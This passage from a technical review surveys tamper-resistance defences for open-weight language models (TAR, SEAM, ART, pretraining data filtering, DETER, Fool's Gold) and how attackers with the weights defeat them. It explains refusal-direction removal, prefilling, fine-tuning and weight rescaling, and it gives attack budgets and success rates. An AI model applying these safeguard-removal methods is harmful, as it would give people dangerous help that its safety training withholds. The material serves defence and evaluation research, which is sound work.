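TAR was used to remove knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B. The removal was measured with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights and a reasonable amount of compute, such as 500 training steps, but excludes jailbreak prompts.

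On the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before retraining attacks and an average of 35.2% after up to 26 of them. The best alternative method scored 61.3% after the attacks. TAR also lowered the score on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After retraining, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

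As with circuit breakers, averaging over attacks makes TAR look more effective than it is. Tamirisa and colleagues found that its protection varied when the attacker changed only a small add-on to the weights or used learning rates unlike those in training. In TamperBench, a new implementation of TAR lowered the average harmfulness of the chat version of Llama-3-8B from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on two other models.

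### Attacks that skip the retraining

TAR and SEAM both defend against an attacker who retrains the model. SEAM trains the model so that the weight changes from learning harmful text also damage its ordinary abilities, leaving the attacker with a broken model. But a pretrained model already knows a lot that is harmful, so an attacker may only need to stop it refusing.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* with two attacks that involve no training. One, often called abliteration, removes the refusal direction. The other is prefilling, which in their tests started every model response with the same words. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for three collections of harmful requests.

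| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
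| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM hardly hindered direction removal. TAR did better, but its figures are uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports success rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what should be the same attack on TAR. In a later experiment on BeaverTails with a different judge, direction removal succeeded against TAR 83% of the time instead of 26%.

The rates in the table also count a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it. This rule favors the attacker, but when Kuo and colleagues used only the ten most promising variants, chosen on separate requests, they kept 85% of the full success rate on average. Against SEAM, a single variant succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests.

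The edit did little harm to the models. Using one variant for every input changed MMLU scores by 1.5 points or less. TAR itself did far more damage. Before the attack, the TAR model scored 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues then tried their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART repeatedly removes the refusal direction at the layer where doing so makes harmful text most likely, then trains the model to make that text less likely even with the direction removed. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49% with no other safeguard, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

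On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%, but harmful retraining succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. With ART and TAR combined, direction removal succeeded 67% of the time and retraining 43%. ART and TAR each protect mainly against the attack they simulate, so an attacker with the weights can choose a different attack. Nasr and colleagues found the same limitation in adversarial training against text attacks.

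### Knowledge the model never had

These safeguards all start from a model that has already learned the harmful material, whereas filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and left out documents that mentioned topics related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

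O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of expert biology text for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected after pretraining. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make.

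A second experiment distinguishes suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The models protected with circuit breakers quickly regained their knowledge of those threats, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the activations with no norm limit, using ordinary gradient descent without the step that pulls a perturbation back inside a ball. They optimized one set of perturbations, at five layers, to make a model answer 32 questions correctly, then tested it on other questions. The filtered models withstood the attack when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but the attack was surprisingly effective when they saw all the options together. The researchers suspect that the perturbations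 led the models to exploit patterns in the options. This is plausible, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, but the researchers had already excluded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The result for separate answers is the best evidence here that an activation edit of any size can fail because the model lacks the content.

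When the knowledge is missing and not just suppressed, the attacker has to supply the facts, for example in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues showed them a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers helped the models resist this, but no model resisted retraining combined with supplied passages. An attacker who has the passage could simply read it, so the model may add little.

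Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as insults or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful text in general, and found these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. All of this evidence comes from small models with no chat training. The researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

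### How quickly missing knowledge can be taught

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Before retraining the models, they multiplied one group of attention weights by a constant and divided another by the same constant. This doesn't change what the model computes, but it changes how fast the model learns.

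A model with two weights, a and b, and output a × b shows why. If the loss falls at rate g as the output rises, a small gradient step of size η raises the output by about

η × g × (a² + b²)

With a = b = 1, the last factor is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the output is still 1, but the factor is about 64, so the first step moves the output about 32 times as far.

After 293 steps of retraining, the filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right and the unfiltered model 68.9%. Rescaling the filtered model by a factor of 8 before retraining raised its score to 69.3%. On questions outside the training set, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

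The evidence supports a narrower claim than Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. The gap on new questions shrank but did not close, and the comparison applied a helpful rescaling only to the filtered model. Also, their argument about learning speed applies to plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms may respond differently. The experiment covers 293 steps, so it doesn't show what happens after 10,000, but it does show that the number of steps a model resists depends on more than what it knows. An attacker can rescale the weights in one pass, so a fair test should look for the scaling at which the model learns fastest.

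They also prove that a model whose output carries no information about the right answer can still learn quickly. Suppose the right answer to x is x itself and the model outputs a × x, with a = 0. The output is always 0, yet one gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every output correct.

A developer can try to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

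| Method, for a model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, to 20 times in this one, with little change in performance on general text. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. After a longer attack, the suppressed model performed about as well as the word-filtered one on medical questions. The 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests use different endpoints, and predicting medical prose is probably much easier to relearn than answering expert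 questions.

### Letting the attack succeed and spoiling the answer

Removing a model's refusal direction is a small edit that leaves its abilities intact, so another approach is to accept that the attack will work and make the resulting answers unreliable. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone removes the refusal direction, and then to answer dangerous requests fluently but get something essential wrong. He simulated the removal during training and rewarded false answers only when the direction was removed.

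In a harmless trial on Qwen3-14B, he trained the model to produce a marker instead of a false answer. When he simulated the removal during training, the marker appeared in 0.55% of responses before the edit and 99.98% after it. When he trained the marker in the ordinary way, it appeared in 78.31% before the edit and 0.14% after it. The model's state during training therefore determined when the marker appeared.

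He applied the full method to eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After direction removal, 51% to 90% of those models' answers to dangerous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than those of undefended models after the same edit.

The attacker can sample many answers and look for agreement among them. On Qwen3-14B, combining 64 answers element by element gave a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests, or 41.7% if the attacker could also check whether a proposed element was right. Some other models leaked considerably more. The defence doesn't work if an unprotected copy of the same model is public, and by design it does nothing against a jailbreak prompt on the unedited model. Vectors appended to the prompt may avoid it too, since they don't change the weights. Wrong instructions for dangerous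 work can also hurt someone, and Russinovich says that safe use would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

### Size and the attacker's other freedoms

None of these tests capped the norm of an edit, but each limited the attacker in some other way.

| Test | What the attacker could change | Limit that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, retraining | Weights | 1,350 examples, 1,024 steps, a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score |
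| Hossain and colleagues, free vectors | Vectors in the prompt | 100 steps, one group of settings |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Weights | Usually 500 steps |
| Kuo and colleagues | One direction in one layer's weights; the reply's opening words | 96 variants per request |
| O'Brien and colleagues, retraining | Weights | About 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues, activations | Activations at five layers | One set of perturbations for all questions, 64 steps |
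| Rosati and colleagues | Weights, with a free rescaling first | 293 steps |
| Russinovich, sampling | The refusal direction in the weights | 64 answers per request, no independent source of facts |

Only the free-vector attack and the activation attack change the kind of vectors that an ε in CAT or latent adversarial training would limit. Neither experiment measured how success varied with the size of the change, so neither shows how large a change each safeguard can withstand. The other results concern other things the attacker was free to do. SEAM failed because the attacker could choose a kind of edit that its training did not simulate. Booster's protection disappeared when the attacker had more steps and a higher share of harmful data. The filtered models gave good answers when the attacker could supply the facts.

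The norm of a change to the weights is an especially poor guide to its effect. In the two-weight example, going from (1, 1) to (8, 1/8) is a change of length 7.05, five times the length of the original weights, but it leaves the model's output exactly the same. If a weight matrix is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, removing one of them changes the matrix by only about 1/64 of its length, yet an edit of this kind stopped most refusals in the models without an added safeguard. A norm limit on weight changes could therefore forbid the rescaling and still allow the edit that stops most refusals.

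## Which limits make sense for released weights

Every test limits the attacker somehow, because the tester has to stop at some point. The results are most informative when real attackers face the same limit. Someone who has downloaded the model can ignore a perturbation limit, but they can run out of money or time, and they need answers that work.

| Limit | How a tester can measure it | Does it restrain someone with the weights? |
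|---|---|---|
| Norm of the edit | Length of the perturbation, as a fraction of the average embedding or activation length | Only if a longer edit spoils the answer |
| Utility kept | Benchmark score after the edit, as a share of the score before it | Partly, because the answer has to be usable |
| Computing time | GPU-hours or dollars | Yes, if the cost is high enough |
| Harmful data | Examples or tokens of training text | Hardly, for removing refusals; more, for teaching missing knowledge |
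| Sampled responses | Responses per request before one succeeds | Only through the work of finding the good one |
| Skill | Success of people with a given background and amount of time | Until someone publishes the method |
| Other sources | Gap between the attacked model and the best alternative | No, but it determines how much the attacker gains |

### How each limit can mislead

The harmfulness measured under a utility limit depends on where the tester sets the limit. Hossain and colleagues kept only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. When they relaxed the limit to a fifth, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 45% by about 2 points, nearly half the drop their rule allows. Using the same questions before and after an attack reduces this noise.

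The rule also uses one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to represent many abilities. Attacks that cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth also cut scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, an attacker who needed only the ability that test measures could have used an edit that the rule discards.

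A bigger problem with general benchmarks is that an attacker can apply the edit to the harmful request alone and use the untouched model for everything else, so a loss of general ability may not matter to them. They care whether the harmful answer is still correct. A tester can estimate this with a harmless task that requires similar abilities and has known answers, much as Glarou and Jaggi used medicine in place of dangerous knowledge.

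Computing time limits every attacker to some degree, but many published tests stop at amounts that almost anyone could afford. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 34 GPU-hours of retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $100. By contrast, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget. At the same price, $1 million buys about 10,000 times as many GPU-hours as the *Deep Ignorance* attack used.

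Training steps are a poor substitute for GPU-hours. Rosati and colleagues define a model's resistance as the number of updates an attack needs to bring its average loss down to a chosen target. That number applies to one attack protocol, which fixes the optimizer, the step sizes and the weights that the attacker may change. It also leaves out preparation, such as the rescaling that made the filtered model learn faster. Rosati and colleagues say that a claim about the computation an attack needs has to state the computation used in preparation separately.

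The cost of an attack also depends on how efficiently the attacker tests candidate jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak that works across a whole area of harm. It compares an attacker who tests every candidate in full with one who first tries each candidate on eight samples and drops it unless at least half succeed. Suppose one candidate in 50 works, a full test takes 100 queries and a query costs 2 cents. The first attacker needs about 5,000 queries on average, or $100. The second needs about 400 queries for screening and 100 for the full test, or $10, provided no useless candidate passes the screen. A developer who tested only the first strategy would overstate the cost tenfold.

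Running a very large model may cost more than attacking it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory even in its compressed form. That is too much for a home computer, but anyone can rent the hardware.

How much a data limit restricts an attacker depends on what the data is for. Removing refusals takes little data. Direction removal, for example, needs only some harmful and harmless requests to compare, and collections of both are public. Teaching a model a subject it never learned takes accurate text that is hard to assemble, though Casper and colleagues write in their survey that it is unclear how much of a bottleneck this is. The bottleneck may be shrinking, since a capable model can write training data. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into published laboratory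 protocols, then trained their model to find them.

Russinovich assumes the model is the attacker's only source of hazardous facts, so his claim doesn't cover someone who can supply the correct values independently. He argues that such a person already has what the defence withholds. This is reasonable if the person has all the facts, but less so if they can only check a few. An attacker who could do that did much better in his sampling tests.

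The number of responses is a natural limit for a hosted service. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers. It defines each attacker by a query budget, a data budget and the kind of access the service allows, and it doesn't limit what the attacker computes locally. With downloaded weights, the queries are local too, so neither budget applies and computing time is the only limit left.

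The number of attempts an attack needs still matters when each attempt has consequences. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. They judge this feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code offline, but likely to deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. A puzzle also has a definite solution, so the attacker knows when to stop, unlike someone sampling answers to a chemistry question.

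A lack of skill limits an attacker only until somebody shares the method. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026) and found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked without any change. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported that this model answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started its reply with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack needs no gradients or training, so a developer who had measured only the effort needed to retrain this model would have missed a much easier attack.

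A comparison with other sources measures how much a release adds to what people can already get. This is the right comparison for a single release, but the baseline can rise with each one. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to 2 points above the best open one on some dangerous task. After ten releases the best score could be 20 points higher, even though each release stayed within the limit. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

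### A claim that a test could refute

For example, a robustness claim could combine some of these limits by stating that no edit using under 50 GPU-hours and leaving at least 90% of benchmark utility raises harmful success above 20%. This claim would be false if a single attacker with $150 of rented hardware found a working edit of any size, whereas a claim with a perturbation limit covers only edits within that limit.

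To support it, a developer would need at least these experiments:

1. The same attacks on a version of the model without the safeguard, to check that the search is strong enough.
2. Attacks of every kind that the word "edit" covers: free vectors in the prompt, activation edits, removal of one or several directions, and weight changes, with and without help such as a prefilled opening. A developer who tests only some of them should name those in the claim.
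3. Searches that spend well over 50 GPU-hours. The claim concerns what an attacker could do with 50 hours if they searched well, and a tester who stops at 50 will often miss that.
4. Utility scores for each successful edit, on a general benchmark and on a harmless task close to the harmful one.
5. Several responses per request, a judge that checks whether the answer is useful, and the judge's error rate on harmless responses.
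6. An attempt by people outside the company. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in tests by other groups is several hundred steps.

The claim also has to state which hours count. If the tester tries 40 settings at 3 GPU-hours each and one works, the search takes 120 GPU-hours, but a second attacker who knows the settings needs only 3. The claim may therefore hold if search time counts and fail if it covers attackers who already know the settings. The lower figure is safer to report because settings are easy to share. An attacker's search can also be much shorter than the tester's, even on bigger models, which have more layers to search. With 20 randomly chosen variants of the direction-removal edit, Kuo and colleagues recovered on average 64% of the full search's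 success on models with 1 billion parameters and 66% on models with 8 billion.

The number of requests also matters. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 400 requests, the measured rate is 15%, and at 95% confidence the true rate is below about 18%, which supports a Z of 20%. If it succeeds on 6 of 40, the measured rate is the same but the upper limit is about 27.5%, so the test does not support the claim. Many defence papers from 2024 to 2026 used 40 requests.

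Experiments can refute a claim that begins "no edit" but can't prove it, so a careful developer would write "none of the edits we tried" and say how much they spent trying. All 21 models in TamperBench scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after attacks that kept nine-tenths of their utility. Even the weaker claim would therefore be false for every one of them if it used that utility limit and a harmfulness ceiling of 0.5, unless X were below the cost of a short training run.

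### Curves instead of single rates

One success rate answers the question for one budget, and different readers worry about different attackers. Here are two invented models under attack, with the best success rate among all edits that cost at most the given time and keep 90% of utility:

| GPU-hours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 15% | 16% |
| 100 | 80% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |

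A test at only 1 GPU-hour would make model A look safer, but the two models look the same at 10 GPU-hours, and model B is far better at 100. A developer worried about casual attackers would look at a different row than a government worried about a funded group. As with perturbation limits, attack success rates should never fall as the budget grows, so a measured curve that falls suggests that the search was poor.

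Measurements of text attacks show the same kind of difference. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varies the number of attempts an attack may make per harmful behaviour. The attack succeeded within ten attempts on 100% of behaviours for Qwen3-8B and 96% for Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the number added little. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, most of the gain came between 10 and 50 attempts. A test with a budget of 10 attempts would therefore correctly find a large gap between gpt-oss and the other models, and a test with a budget of 50 would correctly find a smaller one. The paper concludes that a cap on attempts can protect the stronger models considerably, but this helps only someone who runs them as a service.

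A tester can also plot the highest success rate at each level of utility kept, so that readers can see whether a different utility requirement would change the verdict. The theorems of Wolf and colleagues suggest that attacks usually succeed while the model has lost little utility. A safeguard that made attacks work only after the model had lost half its utility would be a real gain, but a test at one ε could not detect it. An ε of 0.1 defines a set of edits, most of which no attacker would choose, and does not correspond to a particular cost or level of utility.

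### Where a norm limit is the right one

A norm limit makes sense where someone can enforce it. Fort gives two cases in which outsiders might supply vectors to a model they don't control: a model that takes images as input, and a system that looks up documents and inserts them as encoded vectors instead of tokens, so whoever controls the lookup controls those vectors. In both cases the operator runs the code and can check every vector before it reaches the model.

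The check needs a reference point, though. If a supplied vector is supposed to encode a known piece of text, the operator can encode that text and reject any vector farther than ε from the result. Operators could also set ε to the value they used in testing, so that the published robustness figure applies to the inputs the service accepts. If the vectors encode a user's own picture, the operator has nothing to compare them with and could only cap their length, which leaves the attacker free to choose their direction. An operator relying on a length cap would need to know how much control a vector of limited length gives an attacker, which Fort didn't measure.

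Certified bounds also need a limit. A certificate proves that no change within a given set alters the result, and norm balls are sets that are mathematically tractable. Suppose a refusal score is 6 and we can prove that it changes by at most 3 for each unit that the input moves. Then no edit shorter than 2 can bring the score to zero. Without a limit on the edit, such a proof guarantees nothing unless the score never changes. But provable radii tend to be tiny. The perturbation limits in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* were at most 0.002, a fifteenth of the distance between the two closest tokens in the model it covers.

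A small ε can be useful in training even if it doesn't match any attacker. CAT uses one to train with little compute and still protects against many text attacks. The only objection is to citing the training limit as a bound on the attacker. The limit may not even be necessary in training, since Hu and colleagues got good results without it.

### What developers disclose

Most developers report how often the released model refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues criticize this because it measures the model before anyone has modified it. The scores also do little to show which model is safer. The *Inkling Model Card* compares nine leading models on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and all score between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 98.6%, the same as Inkling, yet low-skill attackers got past its safeguards almost every time.

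OpenAI did more before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

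Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do, using the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning, refusals fell to near 0% and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

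They then tried to make the model more capable. In biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions from public and internal sources. On a test of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained one beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

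Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, and its score on the professional-level ones rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack has to chain many steps, every model scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures were general ones, such as bad time management or giving up too early. Three other methods, including choosing the best of several attempts at each step, added no more than four points.

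OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have raised gpt-oss's capabilities further. They had removed about half of the biology text from some parts of the pretraining data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such filter. The gpt-oss filter was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result provides little evidence about stricter filters.

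The findings are also sixteen months old and concern one model. The comparison model, o3, dates from April 2025, and open models have since far surpassed it. The method, which specifies a budget and measures capability after the attack regardless of how much the weights changed, has held up better than the results.

Few other developers have done the same. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten organisations with the most-downloaded open language models of 2025, taking one model family from each. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or curating training data for safety. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported a test of tampering with the model, and none mentioned staged release, methods for tracing copies or training models to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do things they don't document.

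Thinking Machines Lab did report such tests for Inkling in July 2026. It ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities and tested variants with refusals suppressed. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company judged the release mainly by whether it would add material risk beyond existing open models, and concluded that it probably would not. It also considered whether features such as image input and easy customization would make harmful abilities easier to use. Four outside organisations tested the model before release. But the model card gives no numbers for the variants with refusals suppressed, no attacker budget and no benchmark scores after refusals were suppressed, so outsiders can't check the conclusion or compare it with OpenAI's.

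The survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 open problems, four of which concern tampering tests. They want common benchmarks, because researchers now measure attacks in different units, such as tokens, steps, computing time or effort, and can't compare results. They want tests to go beyond fine-tuning and cover attacks on activations, pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging models and storing weights at lower precision. They also want to know which attack settings a tester can skip, since nobody can try them all, and how to test the thousands of modified models that people share online. One of their questions about defences is whether a model that doesn't know a dangerous subject makes worse use of documents about it than a model that does. They believe nobody has tested this directly in large models. They ask developers to publish their methods and evaluations along with the weights.

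### Worst cases and higher costs

People who want the harshest possible test argue that nobody can recall released weights. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, it went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey. A limit that holds today may not hold in two years, when GPUs cost less and attacks are better, and the weights will still be available. On this view, a developer should assume that publishing a model with safeguards also publishes it without them, and should decide whether to release it based on what it can do without them. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of jailbreak defences and don't consider a defence secure just because attacks on it take longer.

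A test with literally no limits is impossible, though. An attacker with unlimited money could train their own model and would have no use for the released one. Wallace and colleagues exclude that attacker, and their seven-figure budget is also a limit, but a generous one. The disagreement is about how generous the limit should be and who decides when to stop the search.

Others think it is useful to make attacks harder. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful changes sufficiently difficult. They aren't sure that current methods can do even this, but they think developers can manage the risks substantially better by combining imperfect measures.

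Raising the cost of removing a model's safeguards helps less when many people can share the result. If one person removes them for $10,000 and 1,000 people download the modified model, the cost comes to $10 each. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and many of their users presumably only want fewer refusals. Making such a removal ten times as expensive probably delays it by a few days. Cost is a better barrier against an attacker who wants something unusual, such as a model retrained on scarce data for one purpose, and has reasons to work alone, because there may be nobody to share the cost with.

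A defence can also make each use of the model take more work. Russinovich's defence does this to some extent, since everyone who removes the refusal direction from one of his models has to work out which of its answers are wrong, and may not have the knowledge to do so. The defence would protect less if someone with that knowledge published a corrected set of answers.
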